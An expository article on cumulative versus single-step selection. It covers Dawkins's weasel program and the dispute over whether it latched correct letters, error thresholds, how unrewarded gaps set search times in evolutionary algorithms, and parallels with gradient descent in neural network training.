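# Cumulative and single-step selection, and how far retained partial progress can reach

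## Single-step and cumulative selection defined

Single-step selection and cumulative selection are two ways of reaching an outcome that is rare among the possible ones. Single-step selection draws complete candidates at random, independently of one another, and keeps the best. In each round, cumulative selection makes small changes to the best candidates so far, scores the results and starts the next round from the winners. The zoologist Richard Dawkins drew the distinction in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) to explain how living things could contain structures that no feasible number of random draws would produce.

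Cumulative selection retains partial progress, so it can reach results that random drawing almost never would. But it stalls where the intermediate steps bring no advantage, and small improvements can lead it to a dead end. Experiments on genes, self-copying computer programs and neural networks give some measure of how often each of these happens. AI training also works by retaining small improvements, so the same evidence bears on what training is likely to find, and on arguments about AI risk that depend on what it finds.

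### What random drawing can reach

The best-known image of the puzzle comes from the astronomer Fred Hoyle's *The Intelligent Universe* (1983). A whirlwind blows through a junkyard that holds all the parts of a Boeing 747, and Hoyle puts the chance that it leaves behind an aircraft ready to fly at practically nothing, even with enough junkyards to fill the universe (reprinted in Ebon Musings, *The Tornado in the Junkyard*). Hoyle was attacking the idea that life began on Earth from non-living matter. Creationists later turned the image against evolution in general, which it fits badly because, as Isaak (2004) points out in *Index to Creationist Claims*, evolution gradually modifies existing structures rather than assembling loose parts.

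The arithmetic behind such images is correct within its limits. Haemoglobin, the red pigment of blood, consists of four chains of amino acids, and Dawkins calculates the odds for one of them, which is 146 amino acids long. Living things commonly use 20 kinds of amino acid, so there are 20^146, or about 10^190, possible chains of that length. Random shuffling has almost no chance of producing a particular one.

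A combination lock illustrates the difference between single-step and cumulative selection. Suppose a lock has ten dials, each with the digits 0 to 9, and stays silent until it opens, which happens only when all ten digits are right. It has 10^10 combinations, so a thief who spins all the dials at random needs ten billion tries on average. (Trying the combinations in order would halve that.) Now suppose a fault makes the lock click whenever a dial reaches its correct digit. The thief can spin one dial until it clicks, which takes ten random tries on average, then leave it alone and move on to the next. Opening the lock now takes about a hundred tries. An eleventh dial would multiply the average number of tries by ten on the silent lock, but add only ten on the clicking one.

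Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) gives an old example, a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. Opening it by trial and error takes 50 billion billion tries on average, but only 500 if each dial clicks at its correct setting. In a footnote, Simon cautioned that as a model of evolution the safe may exaggerate how many tries are saved, because it treats every arrangement of the parts as equally probable, while in nature some arrangements form far more readily than others.

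In single-step selection, if each draw succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N independent draws is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is close to 1 − e^(−Np) for small p. This chance is about 63% when p = 1/N, 10% for an outcome ten times rarer, and 0.1% for one a thousand times rarer. So N draws can reach outcomes with probability about 1/N, but are unlikely to reach much rarer ones. With ten times as many draws, a searcher can handle exactly one more dial on the silent lock.

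Fast computers do not help random guessing much. In *War of the Weasels*, the physicist Dave Thomas (2010) used a program to look for the shortest network of straight lines joining six fixed points. Guessing at random, the computer could check about 8,000 networks a second, but after dozens of hours it had found nothing close to the designs that an evolutionary algorithm (a program that keeps, mutates and rescores its better candidates) produced every ninety seconds.

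The 1/N limit matters only if the outcome really is that rare. Calculations like the one for haemoglobin can mislead because they treat one exact sequence as the only success, when a great many sequences might do the same job. In an experiment reviewed in *Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins* (Brem, 2001), Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak measured how many sequences could do one simple job, binding ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. They made about 6 × 10^12 proteins, each with 80 amino acids in random order and each attached to the strand of RNA that encoded it. They passed the mixture over a column that carried ATP, washed away whatever did not stick, copied the RNA of whatever did, made new proteins from the copies and repeated the cycle. After eight rounds, 6.2% of the library bound to the column. The binders fell into four families, unrelated to one another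 or to any known protein.

The eight rounds amounted to single-step selection, because they copied the survivors without deliberately altering them. The binders came essentially from the original draw, and repeated washing separated them from the rest. Keefe and Szostak estimated that about one in 10^11 random proteins of this length has such an activity. That rate implies some sixty binders in the starting pool, of which four lineages came through, so the estimate presumably allows for losses along the way. The rate is well above the 1/N limit for 6 × 10^12 draws. It also implies that something like 10^93 of the 10^104 or so possible sequences of 80 amino acids bind ATP, so the search did not have to find one exact sequence.

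There are reasons to be cautious about the figure. The early binders appear to have used their attached RNA to hold the ATP, so, as Brem notes, 10^11 random proteins without RNA might not include one that works. Binding a small molecule is also a modest task for a protein. The introduction to *Selection of a promiscuous minimalist cAMP phosphodiesterase* (2024) states that random sequences rarely fold into well-ordered soluble structures, and that it is much easier to see how selection improved working enzymes than how the first ones arose.

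The second half of the same experiment did use cumulative selection. In rounds 10 to 12, Keefe and Szostak made error-prone copies of the survivors, changing on average 3.7% of the amino acids, and went on selecting. By round 18, the share of the library that bound to the column had risen to 34%, though mutation does not account for all of the increase, because the later rounds also passed the proteins over the column two or three times. The sequenced survivors all belonged to the same original family. The best of them bound ATP, a nucleotide, at least a thousand times more strongly than it bound other nucleotides.

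### What cumulative selection requires

For selection to accumulate, a process needs heritable variation, a score that gives partial credit, and retention of what it gains. Dawkins observes that waves sort the pebbles on a beach by size, which produces real order, but that order never builds into anything further. Clouds sometimes resemble a weasel or a camel, but they do not pass their shapes on to daughter clouds, and looking like a camel does not help a cloud last longer or breed more, so the resemblance does not accumulate.

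Heritable variation means that new candidates differ from their parents but resemble them more than they resemble a random candidate. Without that resemblance, every round is a fresh draw, so Hoyle's image keeps some force at the origin of life, before anything could copy itself. *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?* (2026), a review of the theory that early life ran on RNA, offers a partial answer. Short RNA strands can serve as templates for new strands without any enzyme, and they don't have to do anything useful to be copied. Heredity could therefore have come before function. The first useful strand would still have had to arise by chance, but the mixture would already have been copying strands and could have made more of it.

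Partial credit is a higher score for a candidate that is closer to success but not there yet. The clicking lock gives partial credit for each correct dial, while the silent lock gives none. Most real cases lie between these two, and the useful measure is the unrewarded gap, the number of changes a candidate must make before its score next rises. The gap is one dial for the clicking lock and all ten for the silent one. The score need not refer to a distant goal. In nature it is survival and reproduction in the present generation, and Thomas's program scored networks by their length, without a description of the shortest one.

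Simon illustrated retention with two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who both build watches of about 1,000 parts and are often interrupted by telephone calls from customers. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch, so he loses a few parts at most when he is interrupted. If the chance p of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Tempus completes a watch in only about four of every 100,000 attempts, while Hora completes nine in ten of his subassemblies. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about four thousand times as long per watch, but an exact count gives a ratio of about two thousand. The expected number of additions needed to place n parts in a row without interruption is ((1 − p)^(−n) − 1)/p, which comes to about 2.3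 million for Tempus and, over 111 subassemblies, about 1,200 for Hora.

Retention need not be perfect, but it has to benefit the lineage that made the gain. The RNA review describes a simulation of strands on a grid, some of which are polymerases that copy whatever strand lies next to them. A polymerase cannot copy itself, so it needs other polymerases nearby, and copying errors keep producing strands that get copied but copy nothing. When the strands stayed in place, polymerases clustered together and survived as long as the chance of spoiling a copy was below about 14%, a threshold that depends on the assumed rates of copying and decay. When the program reshuffled the strands at every step, the polymerases died out at any error rate above zero, because although they copied as well as before, the benefit went to whichever strand happened to be nearby.

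### The vocabulary of evolution and of training

An organism's genotype is the genetic sequence it inherits, and a mutation is a change in that sequence. Fitness is the average number of surviving offspring that a genotype's carriers leave, usually stated relative to that of competitors. A fitness landscape assigns a fitness to every possible genotype and counts genotypes one mutation apart as neighbours. If each mutation replaces one amino acid, a protein of 80 amino acids has 80 × 19 = 1,520 neighbours among about 10^104 possible sequences of that length. Selection acting on single mutations can compare a genotype only with those neighbours. Proteins must also keep working while they change, so Isakova (2026) describes the sequences of a protein family as a continuous network of high fitness that traces the family's descent.

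A local peak is a genotype fitter than all its one-mutation neighbours, though not necessarily the fittest of all. A population that changes by one mutation at a time, and only when the mutation increases fitness, stops there even if a much fitter genotype is two mutations away.

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output. Its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training means finding weights that produce the wanted outputs. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs on a set of examples are from the wanted ones, so lower is better.

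Gradient descent is the standard way of lowering the loss. Take a "network" with a single weight w that multiplies its input, and one training example, in which the input 2 should give the output 6. If the loss is the squared error, it equals (2w − 6)^2. Start at w = 0, where the loss is 36. The slope of the loss at that point is −24, which means that raising w lowers the loss. Gradient descent moves w against the slope by a small multiple of it, the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1 the weight goes to 2.4 and the loss falls to 1.44; the next step takes the weight to 2.88 and the loss to about 0.06, and further steps close in on the right answer, 3. With billions of weights the procedure is the same. The gradient is the list of slopes, one for each weight, and every step adjusts all the weights at once:

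new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

Training a neural network by gradient descent has all the ingredients of cumulative selection. Each step starts from the weights that the last one left, and improvements lower the loss long before the network gets anything exactly right. Drawing all the weights at random until one draw fit the examples would be single-step selection. Gradient descent differs from biological evolution in its source of variation. Mutations arise without regard to whether they help, while the gradient gives the direction in which a small change lowers the loss fastest, so gradient descent doesn't need to try many variants and discard most of them.

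In gradient descent, the gradient describes the loss only near the current weights. Where the loss is flat, the gradient is zero and the weights do not move, even if there is a good solution further away. The weights can also settle at a local minimum, the counterpart of a local peak when the aim is to reduce a quantity. The loss there is lower than anywhere close by, but not necessarily the lowest possible.

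## The weasel program and how it keeps its gains

The thief at the clicking lock learns from each click which dial is right, and then leaves that dial alone. In *The Blind Watchmaker*, Dawkins described a small computer program, now called the weasel program, that does neither and still finds its target quickly. It became the standard demonstration of cumulative selection and set off a long dispute over whether it protected its correct letters.

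### The algorithm

The target is a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL. It has 28 characters, and each can be any of 27 symbols, the 26 capital letters and the space. (Spaces count as letters from here on.) The program works as follows:

1. Draw 28 letters at random to make the first parent.
2. Copy the parent many times, with a small chance of error at each letter.
3. Count the letters in each copy that match the target.
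4. Take the copy with the most matches as the next parent and discard everything else, including the old parent. Go back to step 2, unless the new parent matches the whole target.

A single random draw matches the target phrase with probability 1 in 27^28, or about 1 in 1.2 × 10^40. Dawkins's program reached the target in 43 generations on its first run, and in 64 and 41 on two others. The first run took about half an hour in BASIC, a slow programming language. After he rewrote the program in Pascal, it took 11 seconds. He estimated that the same computer would need about 10^30 years to reach the target by drawing whole phrases at random.

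The book prints the best phrase of every tenth generation. In the first run, the starting phrase had 3 correct letters, and the best phrase had 11 at generation 10, 20 at generation 20, 24 at generation 30 and 27 at generation 40. Progress slows towards the end because fewer wrong letters remain for a lucky error to correct. It never stops for long, because each additional correct letter raises the score, so a single correct change is always enough for a gain. A score that rewarded only whole words would make the search far harder. Dawkins warned that the model is misleading in one respect, because evolution has no distant target.

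### Three versions and their run times

Dawkins did not say how many copies the program made or how often it made copying errors, and others have since written programs that differ from his in important ways.

A latching program keeps every correct letter permanently and redraws all the wrong ones in each round. William Dembski, a mathematician and prominent advocate of intelligent design (the view that some features of living things are the work of a designer), long believed this was Dawkins's method. The probability that a given letter is still wrong after k rounds is (26/27)^k, so the probability that all 28 are right by then is (1 − (26/27)^k)^28. The average number of rounds needed is about 105. The median is 98, according to *Weasel Ware*, a web page that accompanies simulations by Dembski and his colleagues.

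With latching, the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the phrase's length, so a phrase of 20,000 letters would take about 280 rounds. Wilf and Ewens deliberately used this kind of rule in a model of evolution with 20,000 genes, preserving each improved gene once it has appeared. *Time and Information in Evolution* (2012) contrasts their model with Dawkins's program.

A program can also work on one string at a time. It picks one of the 28 positions at random, puts a random symbol there, and keeps the result only if more letters match. With k letters wrong, the chance that a change helps is k/28 × 1/27, so the next gain takes 756/k trials on average. Adding these up from 28 wrong letters down to one gives

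27 × 28 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/28) ≈ 2,969 trials,

which is also the figure in *The Original Weasels?* (2009). (A random starting string usually has a letter or so right already, which saves about thirty trials.) The last letter alone takes 756 trials, a quarter of the total. This program has no latching rule, yet it never loses a correct letter, because it changes one letter at a time and rejects every change that lowers the score.

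Dawkins's own version breeds from a population of copies and does not lock correct letters in place. With 100 copies and a 5% chance of error at each letter, such a program takes 79 generations on average and examines about 7,900 copies. His three runs took fewer generations. He may have used more copies, or changed exactly one letter in each.

Some evidence for the one-letter method appeared in September 2009, when Dembski posted two programs that an anonymous correspondent had sent him as Dawkins's originals. One of them made 100 copies in each generation and redrew one letter in each copy. *The Original Weasels?* gives an average of 47.6 generations for this program, which fits the runs in the book. The computer scientist Tom English (2009), in *Never look a gift weasel in the mouth*, doubted that the program was genuine and calculated a 3.7% chance that it would progress as fast as the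 first printed run. But English took that run to have 22 letters right at generation 20. The phrase in the book has 20 right, and a program of this kind would average 19 or 20 by then, so his calculation is not evidence against the program. The program's origin is still unproven, and Dawkins no longer has his code.

Generations can be a misleading unit for comparing these programs, because one generation may contain hundreds of copies. Elsberry's *The “Weasel” Saga* includes a run that took 41 generations of 250 copies, or 10,250 strings. The latching program needs about a hundred strings, the single-string program about three thousand, and the population-based programs between about five and ten thousand. The slowest of these needs about a hundred times as many strings as the fastest, while random drawing needs some 10^36 times as many as the slowest.

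### The dispute over latching

Dembski first described the program as latching in a 1999 essay. *Weaseling It Right At Last*, from the National Center for Science Education, an American organisation that defends the teaching of evolution, recounts that he repeated the description at a conference in 2000, then in a book, and again in a 2009 journal paper with the engineer Robert Marks. The 2009 paper called the procedure partitioned search and calculated its efficiency. Dembski presented this as a critique of Dawkins's program in *New Peer-Reviewed Pro-ID Article in Mainstream Math/Eng Literature* (2009).

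Wesley Elsberry, then a graduate student, had emailed Dembski in October 2000 to ask where the latching steps came from, since nothing like them appears in the book. He also objected to Dembski's comparison of 10^40 tries for pure chance with 40 tries for the program, because the 40 were generations and each contained many tries. Elsberry got no reply. He reprinted the email in *Today is a Fine Day for a Woollen Kettle* (Elsberry 2007).

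The case for latching rested on the lines that Dawkins printed, in which a letter stays right once it comes right. But the book shows only the best phrase from every tenth generation, so a brief loss would rarely be visible. *Dembski Weasels Out*, a post on the evolution blog The Panda's Thumb, tested this with a program that changed one letter in each copy and protected none. With 100 copies, a log of eleven consecutive generations contained no lost letters. With 50 copies, the same program lost correct letters and still reached the target.

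Better evidence came from a 1987 BBC *Horizon* film in which Dawkins demonstrated the program. In *Dembski, “Weasel”, and Video-Level Evidence*, Elsberry pointed out to Dembski and Marks that letters matching the target appear, vanish and reappear in the film. Dembski accepted that the film showed no latching, but wondered whether Dawkins had used a different program for the book. According to the Panda's Thumb post, the film shows all the copies rather than only the best ones, which would explain much of the flicker. But a program that latched in Dembski's sense would never alter a correct letter in any copy, so the film rules out latching for the program it shows. Elsberry had asked Dawkins about the book's program in 2000, and Dawkins said that it did not latch.

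Dembski's side eventually gave up the latching claim. *Weasel Ware* now calls the latching interpretation "wrong", on the ground that Dawkins's wording implies several offspring in each generation. *Efficient Per Query Information Extraction from a Hamming Oracle* (Ewert, Montañez and colleagues, 2010), which Dembski and Marks co-wrote, analysed several programs that score a phrase only by its number of mismatches. Dembski's 2014 book *Being as Communion* describes the program correctly, with 100 copies and a 5% error rate. NCSE notes that the book's sample run loses a correct letter between the seventh and eighth generations.

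The mistake matters because latching would require a cell to recognise which parts of its genetic sequence were already correct and shield only those from copying errors. Elsberry points out that there is no biological evidence of any such general mechanism. If cumulative selection depended on it, the weasel program would be a poor guide to evolution. The objection that the target phrase supplies the answer is separate and applies with or without latching.

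Elsberry (2008), in *Dembski and Marks Are Still Mischaracterizing Dawkins' “Weasel”*, measured how much latching helps by running latching and non-latching programs 100 times at each of a range of error rates. The non-latching program examined two to three times as many strings on average at low error rates, and slightly over ten times as many once a typical copy contained two or more errors. In The Panda's Thumb's *Weasles on Parade* (2009), Ian Musgrave found that "locked" runs were only about 20% faster, with four runs for each setting. Elsberry's test is the better measure of latching because Musgrave's locked program did not protect individual letters. It kept an unaltered copy of the parent in every generation, which makes little difference if the population nearly always contains a perfect copy anyway.

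### Why gains survive copying errors

Most copies in the weasel program are worse than their parent. If a parent of length L has C letters right, and each letter has a chance u of being redrawn at random, Elsberry's formula for the average change in the number of correct letters is

u(L − C)/27 − 26uC/27.

The left-hand term is the average number of wrong letters that become right, and the right-hand term is the average number of right letters that become wrong. For a parent one letter short of the target, with u at 5%, the average gain is 0.002 letters and the average loss is 1.3. The average copy is worse than its parent once the parent has at least two letters right.

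The program still makes progress because it breeds only from the best copy, so the average copy has no influence. The probability that a copy has no errors is 0.95^28, or about 0.24. The probability that all 100 copies contain an error is 0.76^100, or about two in a trillion. In practically every generation, then, at least one copy is as good as the parent, and the next parent is no worse than the current one. When a copy gains a letter without losing another, the program breeds from it, and the next generation starts with that gain.

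The program tends to keep its score, but it can lose any particular correct letter. A copy that loses one correct letter and gains another ties with an exact copy of the parent, and the program may choose it. The score falls only if every copy in a generation is worse than the parent. For the version that changes exactly one letter in each copy, *The Original Weasels?* gives the probability of this happening at least once in a run as 84% with 30 copies, 30% with 50, and about 0.5% with 100. A large enough population can therefore produce the lack of setbacks in the printed runs, which Dembski took as evidence of a latching rule.

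### Where retention fails

Retention and variation compete, because the errors that supply new letters also destroy old ones. If a program makes λ copies of a parent with L correct letters, and each letter has an error chance u, the expected number of perfect copies is λ(1 − u)^L. Gains are safe while this number is well above 1, and they begin to slip away as it approaches 1. For the 28-letter phrase, the average length of a run changes as follows:

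| Error rate per letter | Perfect copies expected out of 25 | Average generations with 25 copies | Perfect copies expected out of 100 | Average generations with 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9 | 534 | 75 | 145 |
| 5% | 5.9 | 266 | 24 | 79 |
| 8% | 2.4 | 1,394 | 9.7 | 96 |
| 10% | 1.3 | about 400,000 | 5.2 | 123 |

At a 1% error rate the program is slow because most copies are identical to the parent. With 25 copies per generation, raising the error rate from 5% to 10% makes the search about 1,500 times longer. With 100 copies, the same increase makes it only about 50% longer.

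Longer phrases have the same problem at a fixed error rate. With 100 copies and 5% errors, the expected number of perfect copies falls below 1 at about 90 letters, and more than a third of generations would then contain no perfect copy. If the target had 200 letters, the program would climb quickly at first and then hover at around a hundred correct letters, losing them about as fast as it found new ones. Ewert and colleagues describe the same behaviour in their model with a fixed error rate, where efficiency declines slowly and then "suddenly collapses". They explain that a phrase one letter short of the target will take a very long time to gain the last letter if every copy also contains about ten errors.

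The remedy is to lower the error rate as the phrase gets longer. If each copy contains one error on average, so that u = 1/L, the chance that a copy is error-free is close to 1/e, or about 37%, whatever the length. Three copies would then include about one error-free copy per generation on average. But three copies would be too few to finish the phrase, because all three would contain errors in about a quarter of generations, and the chance of gaining the last missing letter in any generation is far smaller.

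Rowe and Sudholt (2014), in *The choice of the offspring population size in the (1,λ) evolutionary algorithm*, worked out how many copies are enough. Their algorithm is the weasel program with a two-symbol alphabet. One parent produces λ copies of a string of L bits, each bit flips with probability 1/L, and the copy with the most ones becomes the next parent. They found a sharp threshold at λ = log L, where the logarithm has base e/(e − 1), or about 1.58. The running time grows as a power of the length above this threshold and exponentially below it. This is the threshold because the chance that all λ copies are damaged, about (1 − 1/e)^λ, has to be smaller than the chance of gaining the last bit, which is of the order of 1/L. A string of a million bits needs only about 31 copies.

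The same comparison of losses with gains gives the weasel program a stricter limit than 90 letters. With 100 copies and 5% errors, a parent one letter short of the target is as likely to slip back as to finish once the phrase is a little over 60 letters long. The simpler condition applies better when a population keeps many parents, because one parent's unlucky generation does not lose the gain. For that case, *The Efficiency Threshold for the Offspring Population Size of the (μ,λ) EA* (2019) puts the requirement at more than about e (roughly 2.7) copies per parent.

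The chemist Manfred Eigen derived a limit of this form in 1971 for molecules that copy themselves. A sequence that replicates σ times as fast as the average of its mutants persists only if σ(1 − u)^L is greater than 1. For a small error rate u, this means that L must be less than about (ln σ)/u, a limit known as Eigen's error threshold. Here σ takes the place of the number of copies in the weasel program. A sequence that replicates ten times as fast as its mutants, with an error rate of 1% per letter, can be at most about 230 letters long. Beyond that length mutants displace it, however useful it is. Because the length enters the condition as an exponent and σ as a factor, multiplying σ by ten only doubles the limit in this example, while cutting the error rate to a tenth raises it tenfold. This is a problem for theories of the origin of life, because accurate copying in modern cells depends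 on enzymes, and a sequence long enough to encode such enzymes would itself have needed accurate copying.

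## How unrewarded gaps set the length of a search

The weasel program is quick because a single correct letter always raises the score. Suppose instead that the program scores only complete blocks of K letters in the same 28-letter phrase. It redraws all the letters of a block at random until the whole block is correct, then keeps it and moves on to the next. Each draw succeeds with probability 1 in 27^K, so a block takes 27^K draws on average.

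| Letters per block (K) | Number of blocks | Average draws per block | Average draws for the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 27 | 756 |
| 2 | 14 | 729 | 10,206 |
| 4 | 7 | 531,441 | 3.7 million |
| 7 | 4 | 1.0 × 10^10 | 4.2 × 10^10 |
| 14 | 2 | 1.1 × 10^20 | 2.2 × 10^20 |
| 28 | 1 | 1.2 × 10^40 | 1.2 × 10^40 |

The first row agrees with the estimate in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (2024), which multiplies the length of the phrase by the number of keys on the typewriter. (That paper also describes Dawkins's program as leaving each correct letter alone, so the latching misreading has outlived Dembski's version of it.)

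At a million draws a second, a computer would finish the 28-letter phrase in about four seconds with blocks of four letters, in half a day with blocks of seven, and in seven million years with blocks of fourteen. Lengthening the phrase increases the number of draws far less than lengthening the blocks does. With blocks of four, a phrase of 28,000 letters takes about 3.7 billion draws, fewer than the 28-letter phrase takes with blocks of seven.

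If the blocks differ in size, the largest one determines how long the search takes. Suppose the program gives credit for each of the first 21 letters separately, but for the last seven only as a group. The first 21 take about 570 draws and the last seven take ten billion. The size of the largest unrewarded gap is therefore a much better guide to the length of a search than the total number of changes.

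The figure of 27^K applies when only one sequence of letters earns credit in each block. If a thousand different seven-letter sequences earn credit, the wait falls from ten billion draws to ten million. A search that changes one letter at a time can cross a gap of two or more letters only if it can accept changes that leave its score the same.

### Improving many sites in parallel

Wilf and Ewens (2010), in *There's plenty of time for evolution*, used the rule of the latching program to answer an old argument against evolution. Suppose an organism has to improve L genes, each with a 1-in-A chance of improving in one round of mutation. If all of them had to improve in the same round, the change would have probability 1 in A^L per round and take about A^L rounds. Wilf and Ewens replied that the improvements need not arrive together, because a lineage keeps a better gene for the eye while a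 better gene for the liver spreads.

In their model, each gene that has not yet improved gets a fresh 1-in-A chance in every round. After r rounds, about L(1 − 1/A)^r genes still lack their improvement. That number falls to one when r reaches ln L / ln(A/(A − 1)), which is close to A ln L when A is large. The mean is somewhat higher, because the last gene or two tend to lag:

(ln L + 0.577) / ln(A/(A − 1)) + 1/2.

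Wilf and Ewens use an example with 20,000 genes. A million births a year, with about five mutations each in genes or regulatory DNA, supply about 250 new mutations per gene. They guess that one in 10,000 of these is an improvement, which makes A equal to 40. Improving all the genes in the same round would take about 10^32,000 rounds. (The paper prints 10^34,040, an arithmetic error that doesn't affect the argument.) If each improvement is kept, the paper's approximation gives about 390 rounds and the fuller formula about 414.

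The result assumes that genes improve independently, that each improvement is advantageous by itself, and that the population never loses an improvement. The model also leaves out the time an improvement takes to spread. Taken literally, it implies that a whole genome could be renewed in about four centuries.

Dembski and three colleagues dispute these assumptions in *Time and Information in Evolution*. Some of their objections change the number of rounds but not the way it grows. By their figures, even a strongly beneficial mutation in humans has at most about a 1% chance of spreading, because most new mutations are lost at random while they are still rare. That would raise A from 40 to 4,000 and the mean to about 42,000 rounds, still far below 10^32,000. They also point out that genes close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, so one beneficial mutation can block another.

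Dembski and his colleagues' objection to independence is more serious. The effect of a mutation can depend on which other mutations are present, which biologists call epistasis. Their paper interleaves letters from "all the world is a stage" with letters from the weasel phrase, producing gibberish that the model would score halfway between the two. They then change the model to reward only whole words of W letters, which replaces A with A^W and L with L/W. Their formula gives about 15,000 rounds for two-letter words and about 560,000 for three-letter words.

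This is the block calculation again, and it is correct, but it does not show how large the gaps in nature are. For that, the paper relies on an experiment by one of its authors, which suggested that giving an enzyme the function of a similar one takes at least seven coordinated mutations, a 1-in-10^22 event in a gene of 1,200 DNA letters. However, the experiment tested converting one existing enzyme into another, and evolution did not necessarily take that route.

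### Test functions with known run times

Computer scientists study gaps with artificial problems whose scoring rules they know exactly. They often use an algorithm called the (1+1) EA, which keeps a single string of L bits. At each step it copies the string, flipping each bit with probability 1/L, and the copy replaces the parent unless its score is lower. On four standard functions of 100 bits, the average number of copies before it finds the best string is roughly as follows:

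| Function | What raises the score | Average copies |
|---|---|---|
| OneMax | Each correct bit | 1,100 |
| LeadingOnes | Each bit added to an unbroken correct run from the left | 8,600 |
| Needle | Only the complete string | 2 × 10^30 |
| Trap | Each wrong bit, except that the fully correct string scores highest | 10^200 |

The gap is one bit on both OneMax and LeadingOnes, but OneMax rewards a correct bit anywhere in the string, while LeadingOnes rewards it only once every bit to its left is correct. *Running Time Analysis of the (1+1)-EA for OneMax and LeadingOnes* (2017) gives run times of order L log L for OneMax and L² for LeadingOnes. *Fourier Analysis Meets Runtime Analysis* (Doerr and Kelley, 2023) describes LeadingOnes as the first counterexample to a claim that the (1+1)-EA solves every single-peaked problem in time of order L log L. Retention also affects the run time on LeadingOnes,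 since the algorithm needs about a fifth fewer copies if it lowers its error rate as the run of correct bits grows.

The algorithm takes about 1.58 × 2^L steps on the needle function, according to a 1999 analysis cited in *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (2020). Drawing whole strings at random takes 2^L. Cumulative selection is slower because about 37% of its copies are identical to their parent and so test nothing new.

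The trap function is far worse, because its slope leads away from the optimum. The algorithm soon arrives at the string with every bit wrong. The only other string it will then accept is the correct one, which it can reach only by flipping all L bits in a single copy, with probability 1 in L^L. For 100 bits, drawing strings at random would be about 10^170 times faster. On any function of L bits, this algorithm takes at most L^L steps on average.

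Occasionally accepting a worse string can help a search on a deceptive function. Doerr and Kelley mention a milder deceptive function, which scores bits in pairs from left to right and ranks a pair with two wrong bits above a pair with one. The (1+1) EA is significantly slower on it than the Metropolis algorithm, which sometimes moves to a worse string.

Doerr and Kelley analysed a function between LeadingOnes and the needle, which gives credit for complete blocks of K bits, in order from the left. By their formula, doubling the length of the string quadruples the run time. Doubling the block size from 8 bits to 16 multiplies the run time by about 59, and going from 16 to 32 multiplies it by about 16,000.

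### The Royal Road races

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of strings and recombines them, so that a child takes part of its string from one parent and the rest from another. The computer scientist John Holland proposed that such algorithms work by joining short useful blocks that different members have found. To study this, Mitchell, Forrest and Holland, in *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms* (1992), proposed a class of functions that they expected to suit recombination. One of the simplest scores a string of 64 bits, divided into eight blocks of eight. Each complete block earns eight points, and an incomplete block earns nothing.

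The genetic algorithm was slower than the best simple hill climber, which changes one string a bit at a time. In *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?* (1994), Mitchell, Holland and Forrest ran each method 200 times. The genetic algorithm needed 61,334 evaluations on average, and the best hill climber needed 6,179. Two other hill climbers did not finish within the limit of 256,000.

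Mitchell and Forrest explain in *Fitness Landscapes* that the hill climbers differed in how they treated ties. The two that failed accepted only changes that raised the score. Unless some block was a single bit short of completion, they found no such change and restarted from a new random string. The successful one also accepted changes that left the score the same, so it could keep changing bits in incomplete blocks until it completed one.

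Its run time follows from the block calculation. Finding one block of eight bits this way takes 301 evaluations on average, slightly more than the 2^8 = 256 of independent draws. Once it has some blocks, it wastes every flip that falls inside them. The expected total for eight blocks is therefore

301.2 × 8 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8) ≈ 6,549,

which is close to the measured average. Drawing whole 64-bit strings at random would take about 1.8 × 10^19 evaluations.

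The genetic algorithm was slow partly because of what Mitchell and colleagues call hitchhiking. When a string completed a block, its descendants soon filled the population, carrying along any wrong bits the string had elsewhere. This left little variety in the other blocks for recombination to combine.

Mitchell and colleagues also analyzed a perfect genetic algorithm, which would draw a fresh random string each time and splice any newly completed block into a saved string. It would take about 2^K(ln N + 0.577) evaluations for N blocks of K bits, or about 700 here. This is Wilf and Ewens's model with blocks in place of letters, and it is unrealistic in the same way, because the algorithm must know in advance which blocks count. Even this ideal reduces the number of evaluations only by a factor of about N, and the number still grows as 2^K.

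The genetic algorithm did better on a revised 128-bit function with smaller rewards for each advance. It reached the second and third of four levels much faster than the hill climber, and reached the third about twice as often. Neither method reached the fourth level within a million evaluations.

### Broad targets and repeated starts

Only one string succeeds in the needle function, but many different genetic sequences can do the same job. In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) asked how much a broader target helps. They modelled a population searching for a new function among sequences of L DNA letters. A sequence succeeds if at most a fraction c of its positions differ from an ideal sequence. All other sequences are equally fit, so the population drifts at random among them.

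The search time provably grows exponentially with L if c is below a threshold, and only polynomially (as a fixed power of L) if c is above it. *Time scales of evolutionary trajectories w.r.t sequence length* (Pavlogiannis, 2014) gives a condition that puts the threshold on flat ground at 3/4. The threshold is this high because mutations mostly spoil a sequence that is already better than random. If a fraction d of the positions are wrong, a mutation hits a correct position with probability 1 − d and spoils it. It hits a wrong position with probability d, and repairs it one time in three. The two effects balance at d = 3/4, which is also the typical fraction of wrong positions in a random sequence.

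A target can therefore contain a huge number of sequences and still be out of reach. For a sequence of 1,000 letters that may be wrong in up to half its positions, about 10^538 sequences count as successes, but that is only about one in 10^64 of all possible sequences. Bacteria have had fewer than 10^14 generations since life began. If each of the roughly 10^30 bacteria on Earth had tested a new sequence in every generation, they would have tested at most about 10^44. Chatterjee and colleagues also proved that running many independent searches does not make the target reachable if they start far from it. They add that recombination shortens the search by at most a factor proportional to L.

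A single population that starts close to the target will probably drift away and get lost, but starting close again and again does work. Chatterjee and colleagues call this the regeneration process, and suggest that gene duplication could drive it by repeatedly producing spare copies of a gene that is already nearly right. If each start is k mutations from the target in a gene of L letters, it succeeds in exactly k steps with a probability of the order of L^−k. About L^(k+1) starts are then enough, or a billion for a gene of 1,000 letters that is two mutations away. Most of the searches still fail, and the bound holds even if selection does not favour the intermediate steps.

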